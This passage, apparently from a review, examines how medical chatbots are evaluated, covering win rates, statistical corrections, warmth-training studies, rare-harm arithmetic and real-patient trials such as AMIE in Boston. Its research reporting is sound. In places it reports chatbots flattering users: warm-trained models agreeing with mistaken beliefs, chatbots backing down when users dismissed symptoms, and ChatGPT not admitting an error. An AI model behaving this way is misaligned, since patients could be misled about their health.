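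In the twenty-case study, chatbot B won on questioning skill by 14 to 4, which has a p-value of about 0.03. That would usually count as significant by itself, but it is above 0.05/4, or 0.0125, so questioning skill fails Holm's correction, and so do the other three criteria. B may still be the better interviewer, but the study is too small to test four criteria at once.

A less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers either method and applies it to every comparison. A correction for four criteria is misleading if the researchers tested ten. Researchers can also name one main criterion before the study starts and treat the others as exploratory.

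### CPM-MultiAgent as a reporting example

*CPM-MultiAgent* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated patient whose emotions change in response to what a nurse says, and compared it with six simpler ways of instructing a language model to simulate the patient. Each test case contained one message from a nurse, so the study compares single patient replies and emotional changes, not whole conversations with a medical chatbot.

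For each of the six rivals, the researchers chose 50 cases at random from a set of 120. Twelve nursing experts judged 25 pairs each, with one expert per pair. They gave separate verdicts on whether the emotional change was plausible and whether the explanation for it made sense.

Cai and colleagues excluded ties from their win rates but published the counts. On plausibility, the new system's win rate ranged from 86.1% against the simplest rival to 75.6% against the strongest. Against the strongest rival, it won 31 comparisons, lost 10 and tied 9. Including ties in the total lowers that win rate to 62% if they don't count as wins, or 71% if each counts as half a win.

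The paper acknowledges that it gives no intervals or significance tests for the experts' preferences, but it includes the counts, so readers can calculate them. The Wilson interval for 31 wins out of 41 is 61% to 86%, and for 37 out of 43 against the simplest rival it is 73% to 93%. The system's lead over each rival is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and it would remain significant after Holm's correction across all twelve comparisons if the judgments were independent. But the two intervals overlap so much that readers can't tell from this study which rival was harder to beat.

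Agreement between experts can't be calculated because only one expert judged each pair. The true intervals are probably wider, since each expert contributed 25 pairs and some cases must have appeared against several rivals. Results for each expert would help show how much wider.

The researchers did correct for multiple tests when they analysed scores from four LLM judges. Those scores also favoured the new system, but its advantages over the stronger rivals were small and not always statistically significant. The experts' win rates look much more decisive, partly because a win rate measures how often one reply is better, not by how much.

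### What a report should state

A report of a pairwise comparison should state:

- how many cases, raters and judgments there were, and how many people judged each pair;
- the wins, losses and ties for every pair of chatbots on every criterion, with "both bad" counted separately;
- the formula for the win rate, and whether it uses individual judgments or majority votes;
- a 95% interval, and how the calculation allows for shared cases and raters;
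- each rater's own results, if there are only a few raters;
- the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, and how the researchers chose the number of comparisons;
- the results against each opponent, before any pooling or Bradley-Terry ranking;
- every criterion the researchers tested, which one they named as the main one in advance, and any correction for multiple tests;
- any pairs they excluded, and why.

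## What a win says about accuracy and safety

A win means that these raters preferred one chatbot to the other on these cases. It doesn't show that the advice was right, that either chatbot is safe, or that patients would do better with the winner. For example, Chatbot A won 65% of comparisons on empathy but told a man who was coughing up blood to rest and wait two weeks.

Chatbot B's win on questioning skill doesn't show that it is accurate or safe either, because a chatbot can ask excellent questions and still draw the wrong conclusion from the answers.

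In the studies that measured both, raters' preferences were only weakly linked to chatbot accuracy. If the link were strong, preferences would still be a useful shortcut, since collecting them is easier than checking medical advice.

### Doctor-R1

In the study by Lai and colleagues, the five lay raters ranked Doctor-R1 first on all four criteria (coherence, adherence to a doctor's role, clarity and empathy), with ties excluded.

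Two licensed physicians also scored conversations from Doctor-R1 and three other models. The table shows their scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, followed by MAQuE's scores for diagnostic accuracy and empathy, both out of 100.

| | Doctor-R1 | Baichuan-M2 | GPT-5 | UltraMedical-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: safety | 4.20 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 3.50 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.00 | 4.50 | 3.78 | 3.63 |
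| Physicians: information gathering | 4.60 | 4.25 | 4.44 | 3.38 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.40 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.38 |
| **Physicians: average** | 4.30 | 4.31 | 4.03 | 3.47 |
| MAQuE: accuracy | 60 | 57 | 67 | 52 |
| MAQuE: empathy | 93.8 | 65.2 | 47.8 | 80.8 |

The physicians rated Doctor-R1 equal to Baichuan-M2 overall but half a point lower on medical accuracy. On MAQuE, GPT-5 made the most correct diagnoses but scored 46 points lower than Doctor-R1 on empathy. A reader who saw only the lay raters' verdicts would have expected Doctor-R1 to lead on everything.

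The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. The paper reports in one place that the physicians scored 80 conversations and in another that they scored 40 cases. Each average seems to come from very few scores. GPT-5's averages are all exact ninths (3.89 is 35/9), which would fit only nine scores each. The MAQuE accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 cases, too few to be sure that 67% is better than 60%. Lai and two co-authors helped to create MAQuE, so it isn't an independent test of their chatbot.

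The gap in empathy is much too large to be due to chance, and the training helps explain it. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by having it question simulated patients. Another language model scored each message on eight qualities, including safety, medical accuracy and "empathy and clarity", and training made high-scoring messages more likely. A harmful message scored −1 whatever its other merits, and a correct diagnosis at the end earned a separate reward.

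Before this training, the model scored 43.2 for empathy on MAQuE and diagnosed 49% of cases correctly. Afterwards, its empathy score was 51 points higher and its accuracy 11 points higher. Doctor-R1's win on empathy therefore partly reflects the training achieving one of its aims, and doesn't establish general medical skill.

One published case is a more severe version of the cough example. A 35-year-old man says he has had a cough for four days and, if asked, reveals that he has coughed up about half a litre of blood. GPT-4.1 asked about fever, asthma and appetite, and he never mentioned the blood. He told Med42-v2-70B about it, but that model diagnosed a viral cough and suggested cough medicine.

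Baichuan-M2 told the man to call an emergency number as soon as he said how much blood there was. Doctor-R1 got the same information but asked two more questions before sending him to the emergency room and assuring him of its support. Baichuan-M2's quicker answer was arguably better for a man losing that much blood, but the automatic evaluator gave it 0.40 and Doctor-R1 0.90, partly because Baichuan-M2 had used no empathetic wording.

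### What raters' preferences follow

An earlier study, by Liao and colleagues in 2024, directly tested how closely diagnostic accuracy and other automatic measures matched the choices of medical students and lay raters. Variety of wording had the highest correlation with those choices, followed by the share of questions and advice that were specific, and diagnostic accuracy had the lowest.

QianWen, a Chinese model, had the highest win rate on nearly every criterion, but GPT-4 diagnosed more cases correctly (64% against 56%) and uncovered more of the patient's record (39% against 34%). With only 50 cases, QianWen may have been as good at diagnosis as GPT-4, but its wins are not evidence that it was better.

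The low correlation for accuracy is partly due to how the comparison was set up. The models gave their diagnosis after the consultation, by choosing from five options, so raters who read only the consultation may not have seen it. A diagnosis is also either right or wrong, and in many pairs both models would have been right or both wrong, so accuracy could not have predicted the winner. Even so, a reader who knew only which model had won would have learned little about which had diagnosed the patient correctly.

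Gong and colleagues also found that higher empathy did not mean higher accuracy in MAQuE. UltraMedical had the highest empathy score of eleven models and the second-lowest accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both. The correlation between the published averages is about −0.27, but with so few models the true correlation could easily be zero.

Even a more complete answer doesn't always win. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, took 263 questions from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a group of long-term gut illnesses. Specialists had written nearly all the book's answers. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, answered the same questions in September 2023. Three specialists and three patients chose the better answer to each question, then scored both answers from 1 to 5.

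ChatGPT scored higher than the book on completeness, 4.21 to 3.88, but the raters preferred its answer in only 48.4% of 1,578 choices (95% interval 45.9% to 50.9%). The same generation of ChatGPT had won 78.6% of judgments against volunteer physicians on Reddit. The languages and questions differed between the two comparisons, but a carefully edited book is also much harder to beat than a quick forum post.

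ChatGPT and the doctors had almost the same average accuracy rating, 4.12 and 4.11, but the specialists rated the doctors' answers as more accurate than ChatGPT's, while the patients did the opposite. Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to judge accuracy, which seems likely. The specialists' ratings should count for more on questions of fact.

The three specialists were also co-authors of the study, and the research team had helped produce the book. Two raters said they could recognise the two styles, so the verdicts may lean towards the doctors. The paper also contradicts itself on empathy, because the text puts the doctors ahead but the averages favour ChatGPT.

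### Do people notice wrong answers?

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay people trust inaccurate answers less. The researchers collected 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

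| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. Clarity might explain this, since people found both groups of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors'. Length doesn't explain it, because all three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, and were right only about half the time.

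However, the "low accuracy" label was broad enough to include answers that one physician called accurate and the other three called possibly accurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'.

Some of the low-accuracy answers were therefore probably acceptable. The experiment is good evidence that lay people can't reliably tell doubtful answers from sound ones, but weaker evidence that they would follow dangerous advice. The participants were also only imagining being the patient. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but they also write better, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

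Lay raters may also trust chatbots before they read any answers. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey, found that between 63% and 70% of people trusted language models at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including health. Regular users trusted them most. A panel of regular users might therefore be especially slow to doubt a confident answer. Researchers could check for this by asking raters how often they use chatbots.

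Clinicians are better placed to spot errors, but wrong advice can still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. The rate was 35% when the model's advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it didn't. Citations also helped physicians accept good advice, so removing them would have a drawback. Clinicians who judge conversations for accuracy should have the correct answer in front of them, because a well-referenced mistake may otherwise persuade them.

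### Does training for warmth cost accuracy?

If raters reward warmth, developers have a reason to train for it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how such training affects accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version.

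The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical exam questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was also larger when the user stated a mistaken belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree. An online summary of the study uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as "an interesting response".

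This combination is worrying for medical chatbots because patients are often upset and often have a theory about what is wrong. It is also hard to detect in a comparison, because the warm version of a chatbot would probably beat the original on empathy and lay raters might not notice its extra errors.

To check that warmth caused the drop in accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals, or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also lowered accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

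*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The study used a similar but larger set of 15,870 conversations and also trained models on ChatGPT's original replies, so that some models had the extra training without any change of tone. The table shows the share of medical exam questions each model answered correctly.

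| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 58% | 59% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.0 points with the original replies and 5.3 with the warm ones. The 0.3-point difference is negligible on a test of 500 questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem was training on casual conversations that had little in common with the tests. When they trained on examples closer to the tests, most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with warm replies.

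Other results from the same study give some evidence against warmth. Instructing Llama to be warm in every reply, without any training, cut its score on a set of medical reasoning questions from 43% to 22%. When the training was closer to the tests, training on uniformly warm replies also lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. Every model scored higher on that test when trained on replies whose tone suited the subject than when trained on uniformly warm ones.

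The two studies may disagree because of their controls. GPT-4o wrote the cold replies in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, while Shi's neutral replies were ChatGPT's original responses, which may have been worse training data. It seems that careless training can make a model less accurate whatever its tone, and that warmth at the wrong moment can reduce accuracy further.

Doctor-R1 is evidence that training a chatbot to be empathetic doesn't have to make it less accurate. Its training rewarded empathy, accuracy and safety together, and its accuracy rose. When Lai and colleagues removed the rewards for empathy and humility, empathy fell from 4.39 to 3.88 out of 5, but the share of unsafe replies barely changed (0.8% with the rewards and 1.0% without). A chatbot with a high empathy score is therefore not necessarily inaccurate, but its accuracy still needs to be checked.

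### Why rare harm escapes a comparison

Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons, and then an update makes it give dangerous advice in one conversation in a hundred. Even if raters always notice and vote against it, its win rate falls only to 59.4%, a change too small for any study of ordinary size to detect.

Average scores can hide rare mistakes. In the bowel-disease study, ChatGPT and the doctors had almost identical average accuracy scores, but 2.4% of the ratings of ChatGPT's answers were below 3 out of 5, compared with 1.1% for the doctors'. ChatGPT once misidentified the names of common medicines as the scientific names of mosquitoes, and it didn't acknowledge the mistake when the researchers questioned it.

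It is tempting to count harmful events instead and to treat a count of zero as proof of safety. But if harm occurs in a proportion p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

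| Conversations with no harmful event | Rate of harm could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 80 | about 3.7% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

The approximation is slightly too high for small samples (3/20 is 15%). A chatbot that harmed one patient in thirty could still produce no harmful conversations in a study of 80.

The rule also holds only if raters recognise harm. If they notice only half of the harmful events, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The limit could be much higher with lay raters, who may not know that a symptom is dangerous. The count n should include only conversations in which the harm could have happened, because a hundred conversations about colds provide almost no evidence of how a chatbot handles a heart attack.

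Comparing two chatbots on rare harm takes even more conversations. Lai and colleagues trained one version of Doctor-R1 without the rule that a harmful message always scores −1, and 1.8% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 0.8% for the version with the rule. If those figures come from the 500 cases used for the rest of that experiment, they represent nine unsafe replies and four. Two equally safe chatbots would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 0.8% and 1.8%, researchers would need roughly 2,000 cases for each chatbot.

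In a sample of 80 replies, the safer version would have a 53% chance of producing no unsafe replies, and the other version would have a 23% chance. Someone who read 80 replies from each could easily miss the difference between them.

### Why preference still matters

One argument for preference comparisons is that accurate advice is useless if patients don't understand it or leave before they get it. In MAQuE, GPT-5 diagnosed 40% of cases correctly from the patient's opening complaint alone and 85% from the full record. A chatbot can close that gap only if the patient keeps answering its questions. In Lai's tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 33% after one turn and 60% after ten, so a patient who gave up after the first question would lose most of the benefit.

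Patients can also improve medical information in ways experts might not think of. Patients helped answer 20 questions in the book on bowel disease, and the human answers to those questions clearly beat ChatGPT's.

Simulated patients never walk away, however irritating the chatbot is, so comparing their conversations can't show which real patients would have stayed. Raters' preferences can at best predict this, and researchers have to check the prediction with real users. Preference is most useful for choosing between chatbots that have already passed a medical check, because a pleasant manner is then less likely to hide bad medical advice.

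### Adding separate checks

Safety works better as a pass mark, as in Doctor-R1's training, than as one criterion averaged with others. Researchers can decide in advance how many unsafe conversations would disqualify a chatbot, then compare preferences only among the chatbots that pass.

Clinicians should check each conversation on its own, against the case notes and a correct answer written beforehand, without knowing whether it won. They should record whether the diagnosis was reasonable, whether the advice had the right urgency, and whether the chatbot missed a danger sign or said anything harmful.

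Accuracy and safety need separate ratings. In one of Doctor-R1's failures, a patient who had had bronchitis for a month mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines, and the chatbot never asked which ones. The automatic evaluator gave the reply 4 out of 5 for medical accuracy but −2 for safety, because further treatment might have interacted with those medicines.

Researchers can then compare the clinicians' verdicts with the raters' preferences. In a hypothetical example, chatbots A and B each talk with 100 patients, and raters prefer A in 65 comparisons and B in 35.

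| Whose advice was right | Cases | Raters preferred A | Raters preferred B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Only A's | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Only B's | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Neither's | 10 | 6 | 4 |

A has the better win rate, but A's advice was right in 68 cases and B's in 82. In the 30 cases where only one chatbot was right, raters chose that one 15 times (6 + 9), no better than chance. They also named a winner in all ten cases where both were wrong. A table like this takes little work once both sets of verdicts exist, and it would show readers how far they can trust the preferences as a guide to accuracy.

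Researchers should test for rare dangers separately, in a larger test with simulated emergencies, as in SIM-UT. Software can search the conversations for the necessary advice, and clinicians can read the conversations where it is missing and a sample of the rest. The test should include patients who play down their symptoms. It should also include some who are sad, since sadness widened the gap between the warm models and the originals. If a chatbot misses none of 300 such emergencies, its miss rate on emergencies like these is probably below 1%. If it misses any, researchers should find out why before asking people to compare the chatbots for kindness.

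## Checking the results with real people

Suppose chatbot B asks about blood in 60% of its conversations about the cough. If 90% of the patients it asks mention the blood, and 75% of those take B's advice to see a doctor, B gets only about 40% of its patients to a doctor (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75). Tests with simulated patients miss the losses at the last two steps, because simulated patients reveal the blood whenever they are instructed to and never have to decide whether to go.

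The losses could even change which chatbot is better. Suppose A asked about blood in half its conversations, and its warmer manner raised the other two figures to 95% and 90%. A would then get about 43% of its patients to a doctor, more than B. Raters can't see these losses in a transcript, so researchers have to measure them with real people.

### Volunteers with written symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of simulated patients. In this randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 UK-based participants had to work out what was wrong with a patient and what to do about it, such as going to hospital. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* (2026), Bean's team randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3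 or Command R+) or a source of their choice.

According to StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026), the participants pretended to be patients, using a written set of symptoms and some details of health and lifestyle. Bean's team had picked these models because the models recognised the medical situation in nearly every case when given the same information directly.

On some measures, participants who used a model did worse than those who used their own sources. The models could recognise the illnesses, so Bean and colleagues point to the interaction between people and chatbots as a main cause. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

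Real people may leave out the symptom that matters, or may read a reply that mentions the right answer among several wrong ones and choose a wrong one. Simulated patients rarely leave out an important symptom unless researchers script the omission, and they can't choose the wrong answer in most tests because they are never asked to choose.

It is hard to tell whether people with real symptoms would do better or worse than these volunteers. The written scenario listed the relevant symptoms for the volunteers, whereas a man with a cough may not think a little blood is worth mentioning. But he also knows things about himself that no scenario includes, and he has a much stronger reason to read the answer carefully.

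All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at questioning people. Simulated patients have improved too, so they might predict human results better. But researchers who rely on them should show this, since simulated patients did not predict human results well in the one direct comparison.

The University of Oxford (2026), which led the study, warned when it announced the results that language models pose risks to people seeking help with their own symptoms. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in primary care* that chatbots are not yet ready to replace doctors. That may well be right, but the Oxford study compared chatbots with whatever people would normally use at home, so it is better evidence about giving the public a chatbot than about replacing a doctor with one. The Oxford Internet Institute draws the more general lesson that AI systems need rigorous testing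 with "diverse, real users", much as new medicines need clinical trials.

Researchers could use the same design to check a win rate. A third of the volunteers would use chatbot A, a third chatbot B and a third their usual sources, and the researchers would count how many in each group decide to see a doctor about the cough. If the true rates in two groups were 60% and 80%, the researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 80% and 85%, they would need about 900 in each.

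### From patient actors to a Boston clinic

In Google's tests with patient actors, AMIE did better than primary care doctors on diagnosis and treatment planning. But the doctors had to communicate by typing, which is not how they normally see patients.

The clinic study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) announced it in March 2026 as the first of its kind. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October. The earlier preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, counts 100 patients who finished a conversation with AMIE. The *Lancet* version counts 98 because it excludes two who never had the appointment that was supposed to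 follow, and the preprint also leaves them out of its main analyses.

The hospital's ethics committee approved the study, and the team registered its plan in advance. Patients learned about the risks, and that refusing would not affect their care, before giving written consent. The team initially paid patients $25 for the conversation and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow.

All the patients were adults who had booked an urgent appointment about a single problem, and clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. They had to speak English as their main language and have a computer, not just a phone. The team excluded pregnant patients because of the ethics committee's constraints, and mental health problems because nobody had yet validated AMIE for them.

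Patients typed to AMIE up to five days before their appointment. It asked about their symptoms, summarised what it had understood so that they could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. One of seven supervising physicians watched the whole conversation through a video call, with the camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop it in any of four situations:

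- the patient seemed at immediate risk of harming themselves or someone else;
- the conversation was causing the patient significant distress;
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

Afterwards, the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any mistakes. The patient then attended the appointment as planned, with a different clinician, who received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

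These were good precautions for a first study, but nearly all of them also limit what the results can show.

| Precaution | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|
| Staff screened out emergencies | Whether AMIE would recognise one in a real patient |
| A physician watched every conversation | What patients would tell AMIE in private |
| The supervisor corrected mistakes at once | What patients would have done with the wrong information |
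| An appointment followed within days | Whether patients would have relied on AMIE's list alone |

### Patients who don't follow a script

Won and colleagues point out that real patients often describe their symptoms vaguely and leave out important details unless someone asks. In the Boston study, two patients had booked their appointment for one reason but wanted to talk about something else, in one case a pregnancy and in the other a mental health problem. Both had to leave the study partway through the conversation. A simulated patient's opening complaint nearly always matches its record, so simulations rarely test whether a chatbot can find out that a patient wants to discuss something else.

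The study also lost some patients to practical difficulties. Of the 140 people who agreed by phone, 26 never began a conversation. Another 14 began but dropped out of the study, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the protocol. Many patients needed help to log in and share their screen. Older patients took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and medical history to describe.

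The 98 remaining participants accounted for less than 7% of the clinic's 1,452 urgent appointments in that period. They were also younger than its usual patients. More than half of the appointments were for people over 60, but only 39% of participants reported being 50 or older. Of the participants, 55% were extremely confident about filling in medical forms. In the simulations by Shawon and colleagues, the system did worst with patients who had limited health literacy, and the Boston study probably included few of them.

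### No safety stops in 98 conversations

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. According to the preprint, they made three remarks to patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was still in the future.

Reports on the *Lancet* version give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one invented statement by AMIE and five conversations in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. The published count may also include smaller additions. If six is right, a clinic with 1,000 such conversations a month could expect a supervising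 doctor to want to correct or add to about 60 of them.

There were no safety stops, but one conversation did some harm. AMIE listed cancer as a possible diagnosis, the patient became anxious, and a doctor later rated the conversation "somewhat harmful".

Zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a true rate of up to about 3% among patients like these. The result provides no evidence about emergencies, because none of the patients needed emergency care. The worst failures that Mittal and colleagues found with simulated users involved pregnant women, a child with signs of meningitis, and a woman who heard voices. The Boston study would have excluded all of them. Simulation still provides better evidence about those dangers, although it can't show how often they occur.

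Patients also knew that a physician they could not see was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. The Boston team suspects that patients were less likely to challenge AMIE with something they had read online. In SIM-UT, several chatbots backed down when users argued that a symptom was nothing to worry about. Because patients knew they were being observed, the Boston study may have missed the same weakness in AMIE.

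### Patients were harder to please than actors

Physicians who read the clinic conversations rated AMIE higher than physicians had in the earlier study with actors, but patients rated it lower than the actors had. AMIE used a newer model in the clinic, so one would expect both sets of ratings to rise.

Patients rated AMIE lower than physicians did on four questions, which covered empathy, patients' welfare, and how well AMIE understood and dealt with patients' concerns. Fewer than half the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Actors worried less about this, which makes sense because they have no real medical secrets to reveal in a consultation.

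The researchers suggest that simulated consultations may be fundamentally limited as a test of patients' experience. That seems plausible, but patients and actors rated different conversations, and some questions were a poor fit for the clinic. For example, patients gave AMIE low ratings for planning their treatment, which it had been instructed not to do.

Even the patients' ratings may be too favorable to AMIE, because patients filled in the survey after the supervising physician had talked to them and cleared up any concerns. Patients who felt reassured by the doctor may have given AMIE some of the credit. Collecting the ratings before that conversation would have been better, except when a patient needed an urgent correction.

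Most patients said they would use AMIE again, and in interviews many described it as empathetic and easy to understand. Outside raters could not have provided this evidence that a chatbot can make patients feel understood. It doesn't show that a higher empathy win rate leads to a better experience, because the patients used only one chatbot.

### Diagnoses and treatment plans

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians read the patient's records and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%, 95% interval about 82% to 94%). It was in AMIE's top three in 73 cases and first in 55.

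These figures are impressive for a chatbot that could neither examine patients nor see their records, but they may be slightly too high. The doctors who saw the patients had access to AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the final answer depended largely on the doctors' judgment, which the list might have influenced. AMIE did somewhat better in those cases than in the 46 with a confirming test. The list's influence on some doctors could explain the difference, but the unconfirmed cases may also have been easier, or the difference may be due to chance.

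Panels of three physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors', without being told which was which. Side by side, the two seemed about equally good overall. When the panels scored each plan separately, they found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. As in the cough example, the overall comparison did not show this difference.

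The comparison wasn't quite as blind as intended. The panels guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). The researchers had put both plans into the same format and cut the longer list of diagnoses to match the shorter, but some recognisable differences evidently remained.

The doctors did better than AMIE in two areas in the clinic, but in none in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which followed simulated patients over several visits. In that study, AMIE's plans were at least as good as the doctors'.

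The clinic results alone don't show that the simulation overrated AMIE, because the doctors in the clinic had more information. They could examine patients, look up their records and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE knew only what patients had typed. AMIE therefore sensibly considered more possibilities, and checking those takes more tests and more money. Since the simulated visits had put the doctors at a disadvantage, a fair comparison would probably fall between the two results.

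The AMIE preprint had already reported that the doctors' plans were cheaper and more practical, although *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) suggests that academic scrutiny softened the early claims. The study's funding and a change to the chatbot are better reasons for caution. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Halfway through, after 50 conversations, the system had become slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results therefore average over two versions of AMIE.

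### What is missing without a comparison group

Every patient in the Boston study used AMIE, so nobody knows how similar patients would have done without it. Doctors returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, and for 16 of those they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript. They found it helpful in preparing for 33 of the other 44, which is about a third of all visits. They might have found a good questionnaire just as helpful.

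Patients' attitudes to AI also improved after they used AMIE and were still more positive after the appointment. This may have been due to AMIE or to the friendly physician at the end of the call. The people who agreed to take part may also have been unusually open to persuasion. A comparison group that filled in an ordinary form while the same physician watched, and then talked to that physician, would help separate these explanations.

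The title of Google's announcement of the *Lancet* paper, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is stronger than the study's design can support. In interviews, ten doctors described patients who arrived better prepared and visits with more time for discussion. Their impressions are a good reason to run a trial, but without one they don't establish that AI improves these relationships.

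Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, similarly told Hits Radio that a doctor had closely supervised every conversation and spoken to the patient afterwards, so the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without that oversight. She wants larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care and measure whether patients end up better off.

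A team choosing between two chatbots also needs to know whether the winner of a simulated comparison would have won with patients. The Boston study can't show this because it tested only one chatbot. Bean's study tested three models, but it can't show this either unless researchers compare them with one another and with an earlier ranking.

### A randomised trial in two Chinese hospitals

The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a controlled trial of the chatbot PreA at two medical centres in China. Before patients saw a specialist, PreA took their histories and wrote a referral report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The trial randomised 2,138 participants and analysed 2,069.

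| | PreA, without staff help | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average consultation with the physician | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Ease of communication (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

The physicians' part of the visit was 29% shorter, but patients found communication easier and the physician more attentive. This is much stronger evidence than the Boston surveys because use of the chatbot was assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The result also counts against the worry that a shorter visit must feel more rushed.

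Patients, however, didn't save time. They spent about three and a half minutes with PreA first, which brought their total to about 6.6 minutes, compared with 4.4 without it. That may be worthwhile for a hospital with long queues, since patients can talk to a chatbot while they wait.

Some of the other results are less informative. Specialists judged PreA's reports more helpful than the control group's, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any account of the symptoms would have been an improvement. In end-of-shift feedback, 56 of the 72 physicians who had called PreA useful or very useful named history-taking among its most valuable features. That figure leaves out physicians who rated PreA lower.

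The trial tested the history, diagnoses and suggested tests together, so it can't show how much good questioning contributed. The shorter visits and higher ratings also don't establish that the diagnoses were right. The review also covers a small study of another chatbot, Spine-GPT, in which patient histories were more complete. Completeness is closer to what raters mean by questioning skill, but that study didn't randomise its patients.

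### From simulation to patients in stages

Together, these studies suggest an order for testing a chatbot, with a result at each stage that should stop the team from going on.

| Stage | Who plays the patient | What should stop the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulated comparisons and emergencies | Software | A missed emergency that the team hasn't explained and fixed |
| 2. Written cases | Volunteers or patient actors | People choose a safe course of action less often than with their usual sources |
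| 3. Pilot, followed by a pause | About ten patients | The transcripts contain a danger that the supervisor missed |
| 4. Supervised study | About 100 patients | A missed danger sign, or frequent corrections that patients' safety depends on |
| 5. Randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients | More harm than with usual care, or no benefit that would justify the risk |
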